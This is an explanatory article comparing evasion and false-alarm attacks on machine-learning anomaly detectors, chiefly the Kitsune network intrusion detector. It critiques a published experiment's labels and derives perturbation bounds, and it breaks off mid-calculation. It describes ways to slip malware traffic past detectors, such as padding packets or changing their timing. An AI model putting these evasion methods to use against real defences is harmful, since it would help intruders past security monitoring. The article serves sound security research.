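# False alarms versus evasion: which attack on a machine-learning anomaly detector is harder?

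## What are evasion and false-alarm attacks on an anomaly detector?

An anomaly detector is a program that learns from examples what ordinary data look like and raises an alarm when a new input differs too much from them. Yuan and Wu (2022), in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection*, give detecting bank fraud and network intrusion as typical uses. An attacker who can alter the data that reach the detector can make it fail in two ways. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input until the detector passes it as benign, which lets an intruder in. In a false-alarm attack, the attacker makes the detector flag benign inputs, which shuts out legitimate users or exhausts the operators until they switch the detector off.

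### Scores and thresholds

A detector assigns each input one number, the anomaly score. The higher the score, the less the input resembles the benign training data. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, and the inputs whose scores equal the threshold form the decision boundary.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses the centroid detector, one of the simplest designs. The detector averages its training inputs and scores a new input by its straight-line distance from that average. Suppose three features describe a computer's network traffic in one minute: the number of connections it opens, its average packet size in hundreds of bytes, and the number of other machines it contacts. Four benign training inputs, (5, 4, 2), (7, 4, 2), (6, 3, 2) and (6, 5, 2), average to (6, 4, 2), and the defender sets the alarm threshold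 at 3. A new benign input of (7, 5, 2) scores √(1² + 1² + 0²), about 1.4, and passes. A worm searching for machines to infect produces (10, 6, 4), which scores √(4² + 2² + 2²), about 4.9, and sets off the alarm.

The defender could lower the threshold to catch quieter worms, but the detector would then flag more benign inputs. The share of benign inputs it flags is its false-positive rate, and the share of malicious inputs it misses is its false-negative rate. Each threshold produces one pair of these rates, called the operating point.

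Many newer detectors take their score from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short internal description and then rebuilds the input from it. Training on benign data teaches the network to copy benign inputs well. Because the internal description is too short to hold everything, the network has to rely on regularities in those data, and it tends to copy unfamiliar inputs badly. The difference between the input and its copy is the reconstruction error. Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, give the usual formula, the root-mean-squared error:

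s(x) = √( [(x₁ − F(x)₁)² + … + (xₙ − F(x)ₙ)²] / n )

Here x is the input, F(x) the copy and n the number of features. If an autoencoder copied the benign input (7, 5, 2) as (6, 5, 2), the score would be √(1/3), about 0.6. If it copied the worm's input (10, 6, 4) as (7, 4, 3), the score would be √(14/3), about 2.2. The centroid score measures distance from a fixed point, whereas reconstruction error measures distance from a copy that changes with the input, so the low-scoring inputs can fill a region of complicated shape.

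Both designs are one-class detectors, which train on benign data only. Yuan and Wu attribute the popularity of this approach to the scarcity of anomalies to train on, and Kloft and Laskov value it because it can catch exploits that nobody has seen before. A supervised detector instead learns from examples labelled benign or malicious. The malicious examples help determine its boundary, whereas a one-class detector's boundary depends on the benign data and the chosen threshold, not on the attacks it will face. Intermediate designs exist, and Yuan and Wu report that even a few labelled anomalies in training can improve detection significantly.

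### Integrity and availability

Security researchers call evasion an integrity attack and the causing of false alarms an availability attack. The terms come from a taxonomy that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed for attacks on learning systems. It separates attacks by the harm they do (integrity or availability) and also by when they happen. A "causative" attack tampers with the training data; an "exploratory" attack leaves training alone and exploits the finished detector. The taxonomy also has a scale of specificity, from an attack on one chosen input to an attack that will settle for any error of the right kind. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated the combinations with a spam filter:

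| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **At training time (causative)** | Send harmless mail built from the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept them | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
| **At use (exploratory)** | Misspell or reword a spam until the filter passes it | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox |

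The forged-sender attack involves no mistake by the filter, since the bounces and replies really are not spam. Barreno and colleagues had few other examples in that category. In their 2010 survey of published work, they found that exploratory availability attacks on the learning components of systems "are not common", and they suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has more fruitful methods. At that time, research on attacks made while a detector is in use therefore included a large literature on evasion and almost none on false alarms.

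The meaning of "availability" has also changed. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues reserved it for attacks that cause so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes unusable. By 2010 they defined it as denial of service, usually through false positives. Huang, Joseph and colleagues gave both definitions in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). Clements and colleagues used the term to mean trying to make benign traffic appear malicious.

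The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its own taxonomy. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an availability breakdown as interference that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system. An attacker can cause one by poisoning the training data or the model, or by sending queries that make the model slow and costly to run. NIST classes evasion as an integrity violation, and its definition covers changing an input's classification to any class the attacker chooses. Under that definition, pushing a benign input over the threshold is evasion and violates integrity, although Clements and colleagues call it an availability attack. Conversely, NIST's availability attacks include poisoning detectors in industrial plants so that real attacks go unnoticed, which the 2010 scheme would class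 under integrity. Because the labels are used inconsistently, anyone comparing published results has to check which inputs the experimenters changed and in which direction.

### What makes a false alarm false

Clements and colleagues write an attack at use as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a change δ that keeps the distance between the original input x and the altered input x + δ as small as possible, on condition that the detector gives the output the attacker wants and that x + δ is still a valid input. For a detector with score s and threshold T, the condition on the output is:

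- evasion: x is malicious and s(x + δ) < T
- false alarm: x is benign and s(x + δ) ≥ T

Both attacks must also meet a requirement that the formulas omit. In an evasion attack, the altered input must still do its harm. A worm, for example, must still spread. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) includes this requirement in its model of the attacker, who may not break the function of a malicious sample or change correlated features independently. In a false-alarm attack, the altered input must still be benign. Suppose the benign input (7, 5, 2) comes from a nightly backup. If an attacker causes the backup to open two more connections a minute, the input becomes (9, 5, 2), scores about 3.2 and crosses the threshold. The alarm is false because the traffic still comes from a backup. If the attacker instead makes the same machine open thousands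 of connections to hundreds of unfamiliar machines, the score will be far higher, but the traffic may now amount to a flood that any operator would want to stop, which would make the alarm correct.

Harmless junk data falls somewhere between these. Kloft and Laskov classify sending junk data that causes false alarms as an exploratory availability attack, which they call a "red herring". (Barreno and colleagues, in 2010, use the same name for a form of poisoning.) Yuan and Wu define an anomaly as anything that deviates considerably from normality, and by that definition the detector is correct to flag such data. An operator who wants to hear only about intrusions will still regard the alarm as false. Junk data is therefore a doubtful case, and its success is weak evidence of how far a genuinely benign input must move to trigger an alarm.

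Experiments rarely establish whether an altered input is still benign or malicious, as it was before. With images, a person can look at the altered picture and confirm that it still shows the same thing. Clements and colleagues point out that nobody can practically inspect network traffic bit by bit, so they use the distance between feature values as a substitute. A short distance makes it plausible that benign traffic is still benign, but doesn't prove it. NIST also notes that attacks designed for continuous data, such as images, produce infeasible examples when researchers apply them to network traffic, whose features constrain one another.

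### Measuring the change

Researchers measure the size of a change, or perturbation, in four main ways. L0 is the number of features that change, and L1 is the total of all the changes, ignoring their signs. L2 is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature.

The worm in the example, at (10, 6, 4), can get its score below the threshold of 3 in more than one way. Opening four fewer connections a minute moves it to (6, 6, 4), with a score of about 2.8. Lowering all three features by 2 moves it to (8, 4, 2), with a score of 2.

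| Measure | Change of (−4, 0, 0) | Change of (−2, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 3 |
| L1 | 4 | 6 |
| L2 | 4 | about 3.5 |
| L-infinity | 4 | 2 |

The first change is smaller than the second under L0 and L1 but larger under L2 and L-infinity, so saying that one attack needs larger changes than another is incomplete without specifying the measure. Clements and colleagues suggest that L0 may suit network data best, because it corresponds to altering only a few features.

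Raw changes in features such as connection counts and bytes per packet are also hard to compare because their units differ. Kitsune, the network intrusion detector that Clements and colleagues attacked, therefore rescales each feature so that its lowest value in training becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A change of 0.1 is then a tenth of the feature's training range.

Attackers usually find small perturbations by following the gradient, which gives the rate at which the detector's output changes as each feature changes. The same algorithm works for both attacks, except that an evasion attack changes the input to lower the anomaly score and a false-alarm attack changes it to raise the score. Clements and colleagues used all of the following algorithms except projected gradient descent, which NIST describes.

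- The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in which every feature moves by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so that the attacker controls the L-infinity size directly.
- Projected gradient descent takes many gradient steps and after each one pulls the input back within a permitted L2 or L-infinity distance of the original.
- The saliency map attack works out which feature has the most effect on the output, changes it and repeats, which keeps L0 low.
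- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for an input that is close to the original and also gets the wrong decision, by minimising a combination of the two aims, and has versions for L0, L2 and L-infinity.
- The elastic net attack adds an L1 term to the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Three meanings of "harder"

The attacks yield different measures of difficulty, and part of the disagreement over whether evasion or causing false alarms is harder comes from confusing these measures. The most literal measure is the size of the smallest perturbation that works. By this measure, false alarms are harder to cause if benign inputs need a larger perturbation to reach the detector's threshold than malicious inputs do. An algorithm such as Carlini-Wagner gives only an upper bound on this size, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

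Many experiments instead fix a budget for the change, such as an L-infinity norm of at most 0.1, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that end up on the wrong side of the threshold. This can give the opposite answer on the same data. Suppose nine benign inputs out of ten need a change of 1 to set off an alarm and the tenth needs a change of 91, while every malicious input needs a change of 5 to evade detection. The average is 10 for false alarms and 5 for evasion, so false alarms look twice as hard to cause. But with a budget of 2, the false-alarm attack succeeds on nine inputs out of ten and the evasion attack succeeds on none.

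Neither figure measures how hard it is for an attacker to do real damage. An intruder may need to get only one malicious input through. Kloft and Laskov's saboteur wants the operator to turn the detector off, and has to produce an unacceptable number of false alarms to make that happen. Barreno and colleagues represent such differences with a cost function, which assigns a loss or gain to each combination of an input, its true class and the detector's decision. By that standard, the attack that needs only a tiny change to each input can still be the harder of the two if it takes thousands of inputs to do any harm.

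## Where does the claim come from, and do its numbers support it?

The claim that false alarms take larger changes than evasion rests mainly on one experiment with one detector. In 2019 Clements and colleagues attacked Kitsune, which looks for intrusions in network traffic. They reported that making benign traffic look malicious took larger changes and failed more often than getting malicious traffic past the detector. They suggested this was because benign and malicious data lie apart and the threshold is much closer to the benign data. However, their account of the experiment is inconsistent about which inputs they attacked. The most likely explanation is that they swapped the labels on the two sets of results, in which case the experiment found the opposite of the claim.

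### How Kitsune works

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) presented a detector light enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, so that a network's owner could afford to put one in every router. After installation, Kitsune learns from all the traffic during a training period, treating it as benign. It then stops learning and gives an anomaly score to each new packet, the unit in which networks carry data.

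Kitsune computes its score from running statistics on network traffic. It uses each packet's size, arrival time and addresses to update the statistics for the traffic the packet belongs to, such as the sender's packet rate, the mean and spread of packet sizes, and the delays between packets. It keeps 23 of these statistics over each of five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute, which makes 115 features. To give older packets less weight, Kitsune multiplies each running total by 2^(−λt) before adding a new packet, where t is the number of seconds since the last packet and λ sets how fast the weight falls. If λ is 1 and a camera's totals are 4 packets and 2,000 bytes, the mean is 500 bytes. When a packet of 1,500 bytes arrives one second later, the totals first halve to 2 packets and 1,000 bytes and then rise to 3 packets and 2,500 bytes, so the mean becomes about 833 bytes. Packet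 sizes are used in 16 of the 23 statistics, so changing the size of a single packet can shift 80 of the 115 features.

Kitsune then groups features that tend to rise and fall together, up to a maximum group size. It rescales each feature using only the range seen in benign traffic, so unusual traffic can land far outside 0 to 1. For example, if a camera's packet rate ran from 0 to 200 a second during training, a rate of 900 becomes 4.5.

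Each group of features has its own small autoencoder, which reconstructs the scaled values and computes the reconstruction error. Its neurons use the sigmoid function, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. If a scaled value is 4.5, the closest the autoencoder can come is 1, which leaves an error of 3.5 on that feature.

A final autoencoder takes as input the errors of the small autoencoders, again rescaled by their range in training. Its own reconstruction error is the packet's anomaly score. Mirsky and colleagues added this layer so that Kitsune could learn which errors normally occur together. If the errors of two small autoencoders usually rise together, a rise in only one may be a more serious anomaly than the sum of the two errors indicates.

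Scaling twice also magnifies local anomalies, so a single badly abnormal feature can be enough to produce a high score. Suppose Kitsune has ten small autoencoders, and the error of one of them ranged from 0 to 0.1 in training. If that error now reaches 0.5, it becomes 5 after rescaling. The final autoencoder can't output more than 1, so it misses by at least 4. Even if it reproduced the other nine errors perfectly, the score would be at least √(4²/10), or about 1.3.

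Kitsune raises an alarm when

s ≥ φβ

where s is the packet's score, φ is the highest score recorded during training, and β is a multiplier of at least 1 with which the operator chooses the operating point. Mirsky and colleagues call taking the highest training score the naive approach. As an alternative they suggest fitting a probability distribution to the scores and raising an alarm when a score is very improbable.

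Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on recordings of nine attacks. For one of these, they set up a Wi-Fi network of nine household devices and three PCs and infected a security camera with Mirai, malware that takes over devices and uses them to find and attack others. They also discussed two ways of attacking Kitsune itself. If an intruder is already on the network during training, Kitsune may learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal. An attacker could also send packets with random addresses to fill the memory of the device running Kitsune. Clements and colleagues studied attacks that change the inputs of a detector after it has been trained.

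### The experiment

Clements and colleagues rebuilt Kitsune's neural networks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Their version's outputs differed from the original's by less than a millionth on average. They used the Mirai recording and took their attack algorithms from CleverHans, a library of ready-made attacks on neural networks.

Clements and colleagues altered the scaled feature values directly, not the packets. They assumed that the attacker knows the detector in full and can produce whatever feature values the algorithm requires. They acknowledge that such a change doesn't translate directly into a change in the traffic. An attacker who altered packet sizes to change one feature would usually change dozens of others too.

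They also chose the threshold T themselves instead of using φβ. They tried values from 0 to 20. The false-positive and false-negative rates hardly changed over the middle of that range, and at 20 the detector missed every malicious input. They judged thresholds between 0.05 and 1 appropriate and used 1 for the attacks, which is the value in that range farthest from the scores of benign traffic.

They ran four algorithms in each direction on 1,000 inputs and published these averages, with "integrity" as their label for evasion and "availability" as their label for false alarms:

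| Published label | Algorithm | Success | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Fast gradient sign | 100% | 100 | 108 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| Integrity | Saliency map | 100% | 2.33 | 10.73 | 6.97 | 4.87 |
| Integrity | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100 | 7.44 | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| Integrity | Elastic net | 100% | 1.21 | 4.94 | 4.64 | 4.49 |
| Availability | Fast gradient sign | 4% | 100 | 78.00 | 7.79 | 0.78 |
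| Availability | Saliency map | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| Availability | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100 | 22.00 | 8.50 | 5.61 |
| Availability | Elastic net | 100% | 8.74 | 21.71 | 8.14 | 3.60 |

Kitsune rescales each feature by its training range, so an L-infinity of 4.49 means the attack moved at least one feature by about four and a half times that range. The fast gradient sign method changes every feature, so its L0 of 100 implies that this version of Kitsune had 100 features, not 115.

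Going by the published labels, evasion was clearly easier than causing a false alarm. The elastic net attack had to change only 1.21 features on average to evade the detector, but 8.74 to cause a false alarm. The fast gradient sign method evaded the detector every time but caused a false alarm in only 4% of attempts. The saliency map attack also evaded it every time but never caused a false alarm.

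Clements and colleagues tentatively attributed the difficulty of the availability attacks to the "disjoint nature" of benign and malicious data, combined with a threshold much closer to the benign data. As evidence that the data are disjoint, they noted that many malicious inputs fall outside the range of 0 to 1 after scaling.

### Which inputs did they attack?

An evasion attack has to start from malicious inputs, but Clements and colleagues say they performed their integrity (evasion) attacks on benign ones. They describe the inputs as benign again when they say that every algorithm used the same 1,000 random samples.

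At a threshold of 1, the detector already passes almost all benign inputs in the Mirai recording, so an evasion attack would return them unchanged. But the elastic net attack moved about one feature by 4.49 training ranges. Either the inputs were malicious, or the attacks were raising the anomaly scores of benign inputs enough to set off the alarm.

If the inputs were benign, the attack almost certainly caused false alarms rather than evading detection. A benign feature normally starts between 0 and 1, so a change of 4.49 leaves it at least 3.49 outside that range. A sigmoid neuron can only output values between 0 and 1, so the small autoencoder's error on that feature must be at least 3.49. The Carlini-Wagner figures fit the same pattern. That attack changed all 100 features, but its L2 of 3.61 is barely larger than its L-infinity of 3.49, so almost the whole change was in one feature.

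Clements and colleagues don't specify whether the inputs for their availability attacks were benign or malicious. They selected the 1,000 inputs whose scores were closest to the threshold. Right after this, they warn that many malicious inputs lie outside the range of 0 to 1 after scaling. The warning would help in interpreting attacks that start from malicious inputs, but it has no obvious relevance to those that start from benign ones.

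Their explanation also fits better if the labels on the two attacks are swapped. If the threshold lies much closer to the benign data, it should take a smaller change to make a benign input trigger a false alarm than to make a malicious input evade detection.

### The formula that turns scores into classes

Kitsune outputs a single score, but the attack algorithms in CleverHans expect a classifier with one output for each class. Clements and colleagues therefore added a final layer to the network. Their Equation 4 defines it as follows, where S is the anomaly score and T the threshold:

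- output for "benign" = S
- output for "malicious" = 2T − S

A classifier normally picks the class with the larger output. With T = 1, an ordinary benign input with a score of 0.2 gets outputs of 0.2 for "benign" and 1.8 for "malicious", so the classifier calls it malicious. An input with a score of 5 gets outputs of 5 and −3, so the classifier calls it benign. The two outputs are equal when the score S equals T, so the boundary is in the right place, but the classes are swapped.

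In *Adversarial Attacks Against Network Intrusion Detection in IoT Systems*, Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2020) also rebuilt Kitsune to attack it, and they converted its scores to probabilities in the right direction. They set the probability of "malicious" to sigmoid(S − T). A score S of 0.2 and a threshold T of 1 give about 0.31 for "malicious" and 0.69 for "benign".

Equation 4 shows a simple way the labels could have been reversed. If Clements and colleagues gave CleverHans a model with this final layer and asked for inputs that the model would class as benign, the library would have returned inputs with higher anomaly scores. They would then have recorded false alarms as evasions. The formula alone can't confirm this conjecture about their code, because they may have made the mistake only when writing the equation, or their program may have picked the class with the smaller output.

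Another remark suggests confusion about the classes. Clements and colleagues found that the detector's accuracy was almost constant for thresholds below 7 and attributed this partly to an imbalance in the data, most of which they described as benign. But Qiu and colleagues count 122,660 normal packets among the 764,137 in the Mirai recording, or only 16%. Clements and colleagues may have tested on only part of the recording. If they used all of it, they should have written "malicious" instead of "benign".

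### One large step in every feature

The fast gradient sign results are the hardest to reconcile with the published labels. In the integrity runs, the total change was 108 over 100 features. The method moves every feature by the same amount in its single step, so each one moved by 1.08, more than its whole training range.

Any feature that began between 0 and 1 must therefore have ended outside that range. A feature at 0.5, for example, would land at either 1.58 or −0.58, and the autoencoder's copy of it would be wrong by at least 0.58. Moving every feature this far at once will also usually break the regularities the autoencoder relies on. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it is unreliable over such a distance. But a large step in all features is a good way to raise the reconstruction error, so a 100% success rate is to be expected from a false-alarm attack that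 used one.

A step of 1.08 is much less plausible as a way of evading the detector. A malicious input may have a few features far outside the training range, and the step could bring them closer. But a feature at 5 would still be at 3.92, and all the features that had been normal would have left the range. The label "integrity" is right only if this crude step brought all 1,000 malicious inputs below the threshold.

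The availability runs have the opposite problem. If they were attempts to cause false alarms, Clements and colleagues started from the benign inputs closest to the threshold, moved all 100 features by about 0.78 in the direction that should raise the score, and still failed to set off an alarm 96% of the time. That failure rate would be unsurprising if the runs were attempts at evasion. In the saliency map attack, too, changing two or three features worked every time under the label "integrity" and never under the label "availability". Pushing a couple of features out of range can easily spoil a reconstruction, but it is harder to repair an input that is abnormal in many features by changing one feature at a time.

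### The case for the published labels

Other evidence suggests that the labels are correct. Clements and colleagues define the two attacks unambiguously and use the terms consistently in the table captions and discussion. Their abstract describes an attacker who generates "malicious inputs" that fool the detector, which sounds like evasion, although researchers also use the phrase for any input that an attacker has crafted. They kept the same tables, formula and explanation when they revised the paper, and the abstract of the conference version, which appeared in December 2021, describes the result in the same way. The paper had several authors and more than one version, so there were many chances to notice if the labels had been reversed.

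On this view, the only mistake about the inputs is the word "benign" in the description of the integrity attacks, which should be "malicious". The elastic net result would then make sense, because if a Mirai packet is abnormal mainly in one feature, moving that feature back by 4.49 training ranges might be enough to get the packet past the detector. Qiu and colleagues provide some support for this. They examined ten malicious inputs and found that two of the 100 features had the most influence on Kitsune's decision.

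But one wrong word doesn't explain why the fast gradient sign method succeeded every time in one direction and almost never in the other. Nor does it explain the reversed outputs in Equation 4, the comment about malicious inputs beside the availability results, or an explanation that favours the opposite conclusion. Swapped labels would explain all four. The evidence for a swap is strong but not conclusive. Checking the original code or repeating the runs could confirm it or rule it out.

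If the labels are swapped, the elastic net attack needed to change 1.21 features to cause a false alarm and 8.74 to evade the detector. The fast gradient sign method caused false alarms in every attempt and evaded the detector in 4% of attempts.

Clements and colleagues then tuned the elastic net attack. With one choice of settings, it succeeded every time while changing 1.01 features on average, by a total of 4.03 training ranges. They don't specify the direction, but the sizes are close to those of the integrity runs. If those runs were in fact false-alarm attacks, an attacker could set off Kitsune by changing a single feature. It is less clear that such an alarm would be false, because the operator may well want to know about a packet rate four times higher than any seen in training.

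### Other problems with the figures

Even with the right labels, the two halves of the table wouldn't be a fair comparison, because the inputs were chosen differently. The integrity runs used random inputs, and the availability runs used the inputs with scores closest to the threshold. Those inputs probably need smaller changes than typical ones, although an input can score close to the threshold and still need a large change to cross it. The availability figures therefore probably understate how hard that attack is on a typical input. If the labels are swapped, the understated figures are the ones for evasion. Qiu and colleagues found that most malicious packets in the Mirai recording score around 10, well above the threshold of 1, so an attacker with a typical malicious packet may need to change it more than the table indicates.

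Clements and colleagues also overstate the pattern when they say that the perturbations were all larger in the availability attacks than in the integrity attacks. Three algorithms have figures for both kinds of attack on four measures, which gives 12 pairs. The availability figure is larger in six pairs, smaller in four and equal in two. One of the four smaller figures is the elastic net attack's L-infinity, which is 3.60 under "availability" and 4.49 under "integrity". The availability version of that attack changed more features but moved each of them less. The other three smaller figures come from the fast gradient sign method, and they are weak evidence because its availability averages describe only the 4% of attempts that succeeded.

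Some smaller errors affect how far one can trust the individual numbers:

- The L-infinity of 1.8 for the fast gradient sign method is evidently a misprint for 1.08. If all 100 features move by 1.08, L1 is 108 and L2 is √(100 × 1.08²) = 10.8, exactly as published.
- The abstract gives 1.38 as the average number of features an attacker needs to modify, but no table contains that number. The closest figures are 1.21 for the elastic net attack before tuning and 1.09 and 1.01 after it. The abstract of the conference version still has 1.38.
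- In the results of the tuning, a column of percentages runs from 100 to 0.84 and then 0.08. These may be fractions that the authors forgot to convert, in which case the success rates were 84% and 8%.

None of these reverses the result, but they make a mistake in the labels easier to believe.

### Later attacks on Kitsune

If the labels are swapped, evading Kitsune was the harder attack in the experiment. Evasion could still be easy in absolute terms, and later work indicates that it can take few resources. Qiu and colleagues criticised Clements and colleagues for changing only feature values, and altered packets instead. Their attacker knows how Kitsune works in general but can't see its parameters. The attacker listens to the network and builds an imitation of the detector, trained on a tenth as much data as the original. The attacker then uses the imitation to find changes that lower the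 score, and applies them to the real traffic.

Qiu and colleagues used the Mirai recording and, like Clements and colleagues, a threshold of 1. For packets that Mirai sends to overwhelm a victim, the attacker adds meaningless bits to the end of each packet until its score from an imitation of the detector falls below the threshold. Mirai also searches for vulnerable devices with short packets of a fixed size, so the attacker changes their timing instead. Qiu and colleagues report an average success rate of 94.31% in the abstract and above 95% in the body of the paper, with changes to fewer than 0.005% of the bytes in the malicious packets.

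That percentage understates the change, because a delay alters no bytes. Qiu and colleagues spaced the search packets evenly and discarded those whose new sending times fell after the end of the recording. They aimed to preserve the traffic's harmful effect, but a search that loses packets will probably reach fewer devices. About 10% of the packets labelled malicious scored below the threshold before any changes, which Qiu and colleagues attributed to ordinary traffic mixed in with Mirai's. If the success rate includes these packets, it somewhat overstates the effect of the changes.

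Qiu and colleagues' results don't show which labels in the earlier experiment are right. Their success in evading detection with so few altered bytes fits the published labels, but bytes and scaled features are different measures, and a small change to a packet can produce a large change in Kitsune's statistics. Qiu and colleagues also list the distance between malicious inputs and the decision boundary among the reasons such attacks are hard to construct, which fits the swapped labels.

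Qiu and colleagues also caused false alarms by randomly dropping packets from a recording of surveillance camera video. Dropping 30% pushed many normal packets over the threshold, and dropping 50% or more caused Kitsune to flag almost all of them. These figures aren't enough to determine which attack on Kitsune needs the smaller perturbation. Dropping 30% of packets looks like a much larger change than padding a few, but this test used different traffic and a threshold of 0.04, and it measured the change as a share of packets lost.

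In a doctoral dissertation, Hashemi (2021) also tried to make autoencoder detectors harder to evade by training denoising autoencoders, which learn to rebuild an input from an incomplete version of it. This design detected malicious traffic up to 29% better than other recent anomaly-based detectors in normal conditions, and up to 45% better when attackers altered the traffic to evade detection. The larger gain under attack suggests that evasion considerably reduced the other detectors' accuracy, although both figures are best cases.

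All the attacks on the Mirai recording also benefit from its unusually clear separation between benign and malicious traffic. Qiu and colleagues found that Kitsune performs well on this recording with any threshold from 0.1 to 10. In *CAML-IDS*, Vermeer (2019) trained Kitsune on traffic from a working network, tested it on actual attack traffic, and found that it performed much worse than its designers had claimed. On such a network, the scores of benign and malicious traffic may overlap, so some inputs of each class would lie close to the threshold or on the wrong side of it.

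## Which attack needs the smaller change when the threshold lies close to benign data?

One can test the explanation that Clements and colleagues gave without knowing which of their labels are right. Laid out as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

- Separation: benign and malicious inputs lie apart.
- Closeness: the threshold lies much closer to the benign inputs than to the malicious ones.
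- Conclusion: causing a false alarm takes a larger perturbation than evading the detector.

When the threshold lies close to benign data, the false-alarm attack needs the smaller change, because benign inputs start closer to the threshold than malicious inputs do. Moving the malicious inputs further away increases the change needed for evasion but doesn't affect the false-alarm attack.

To cause a false alarm, an attacker only has to push benign traffic to the threshold, whether or not the result looks like a known attack. The argument would work only if the attacker had to make benign traffic resemble real malicious traffic, which would mean crossing the whole gap between the classes, while an evader would still only have to reach the threshold.

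### A lower bound on the perturbation

So far this compares distances between scores, whereas a perturbation is a distance between inputs. To convert one into the other, one needs to know how fast the score can change as the input moves. Let K be the fastest possible rate, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. For any perturbation δ of size ‖δ‖,

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ K × ‖δ‖

To cross the threshold T, the attacker must change the score by at least |T − s(x)|. Combining the two gives

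‖δ‖ ≥ |T − s(x)| / K

The reasoning is the same as for a car with a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour, which needs at least two hours to cover 200 kilometres. The bound holds for every attack algorithm, including future ones.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version of this for classifiers with one output per class. They add up the gradient along the straight line from the original input to the altered one. The outputs can't change faster at any point than the size of the gradient there, so only the rates near the input matter. The guarantee can therefore use the fastest rate within some radius R of the input, but it then covers only changes no larger than R. In their experiments, these local rates were up to eight times smaller than earlier researchers' estimates for the whole input space,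 and a smaller rate gives a stronger guarantee. Later work such as *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same ratio of a gap to a rate.

How one measures the gradient depends on how one measures the perturbation. For L2 it is the gradient's Euclidean length, for L1 the largest absolute value among its entries, and for L-infinity the sum of their absolute values. Suppose a detector has two features, its gradient is (0.6, 0.8) everywhere, and an input scores 0.2 below the threshold. To reach the threshold, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.2/1 = 0.2 in L2, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in L1, or 0.2/1.4, about 0.14, in L-infinity.

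If K is the same for both attacks, the bound is smaller for false alarms when the threshold lies close to benign data. This doesn't prove that false alarms need the smaller change, because the smallest change that works may be much larger than the bound. Comparing the bounds is reliable only for a detector whose bound is exact, meaning that some attack achieves it. Hein and Andriushchenko showed that the bound is exact for linear classifiers. It is also exact for two common kinds of anomaly detector when changes are measured in L2.

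### Two detectors for which the bound is exact

For the centroid detector, K is 1, because the score is the input's distance from a fixed centre, and moving the input can't change that distance by more than the length of the move. Moving the input straight away from the centre raises the score by exactly the distance moved, and moving it straight towards the centre lowers the score by the same amount.

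In the earlier example, the false alarm needs the smaller change because the threshold is closer to the benign input than to the worm. The centre was (6, 4, 2) and the threshold was 3. The benign input (7, 5, 2) scored about 1.41, so a false alarm needs a change of about 1.59. The worm at (10, 6, 4) scored about 4.90, so evasion needs a change of slightly more than 1.90.

A linear autoencoder behaves in much the same way. It has no sigmoid or other nonlinear function, so it can only compute weighted sums of the features. If its internal description is one number, all the copies it can make lie on a straight line; with two numbers they lie on a plane, and with ten on a ten-dimensional flat subspace. Training it to minimise the squared reconstruction error makes it copy each input as the nearest point in that subspace, so its reconstruction error is the input's distance from the subspace.

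Suppose two features are always equal in benign data, so that the subspace is the line on which they are equal. The autoencoder copies the input (3, 1) as (2, 2), and the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. To lower the score as fast as possible, the attacker moves the input straight towards its copy. To raise it, the attacker moves the input directly away. Either way the score changes by exactly the distance moved, so K is again 1 and the bound is exact. (The root-mean-squared error divides this distance by the square root of the number of features. That shrinks the score, the threshold and K in the same proportion and leaves the size of the perturbation unchanged.)

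A linear autoencoder might have a threshold of 0.3, with a benign input at a distance of 0.1 from the subspace and a malicious input at 2.0. Both premises hold because the two inputs are far apart and the threshold is much closer to the benign one.

| | Starting score | Threshold | Smallest L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Evasion | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Evasion takes a change 8.5 times as large as the false alarm does. If the malicious input were at 20 instead, evasion would take a change of 19.7 and the false alarm would still take 0.2. In the original example, the two changes would be equal only if the defender raised the threshold to 1.05, halfway between the two inputs, which is not close to the benign data. So for these detectors, the premises suggest that the false alarm needs the smaller change, as do the results on Kitsune if their labels are swapped.

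Some malicious inputs need no change to evade detection. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct anomalies that lie far from the normal data. In the two-feature example, the input (50, 50) scores zero even if no feature exceeded 5 in training. In experiments on tabular and image data, they also found that non-linear autoencoders can have the same fault. Separation between malicious and benign data therefore guarantees that evasion needs a large change only if the score reflects that distance.

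### Random noise

The calculations above assume the attacker knows which direction to move in. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector could add random noise, which is far better at causing false alarms than at evading detection.

Suppose the linear autoencoder has 100 features and a ten-dimensional subspace. The attacker adds independent noise to every feature, with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.03. Noise along the ten directions within the subspace doesn't affect the score. The other 90 directions all lead away from it, and the noise in them adds up to a typical distance of

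0.03 × √90 ≈ 0.285

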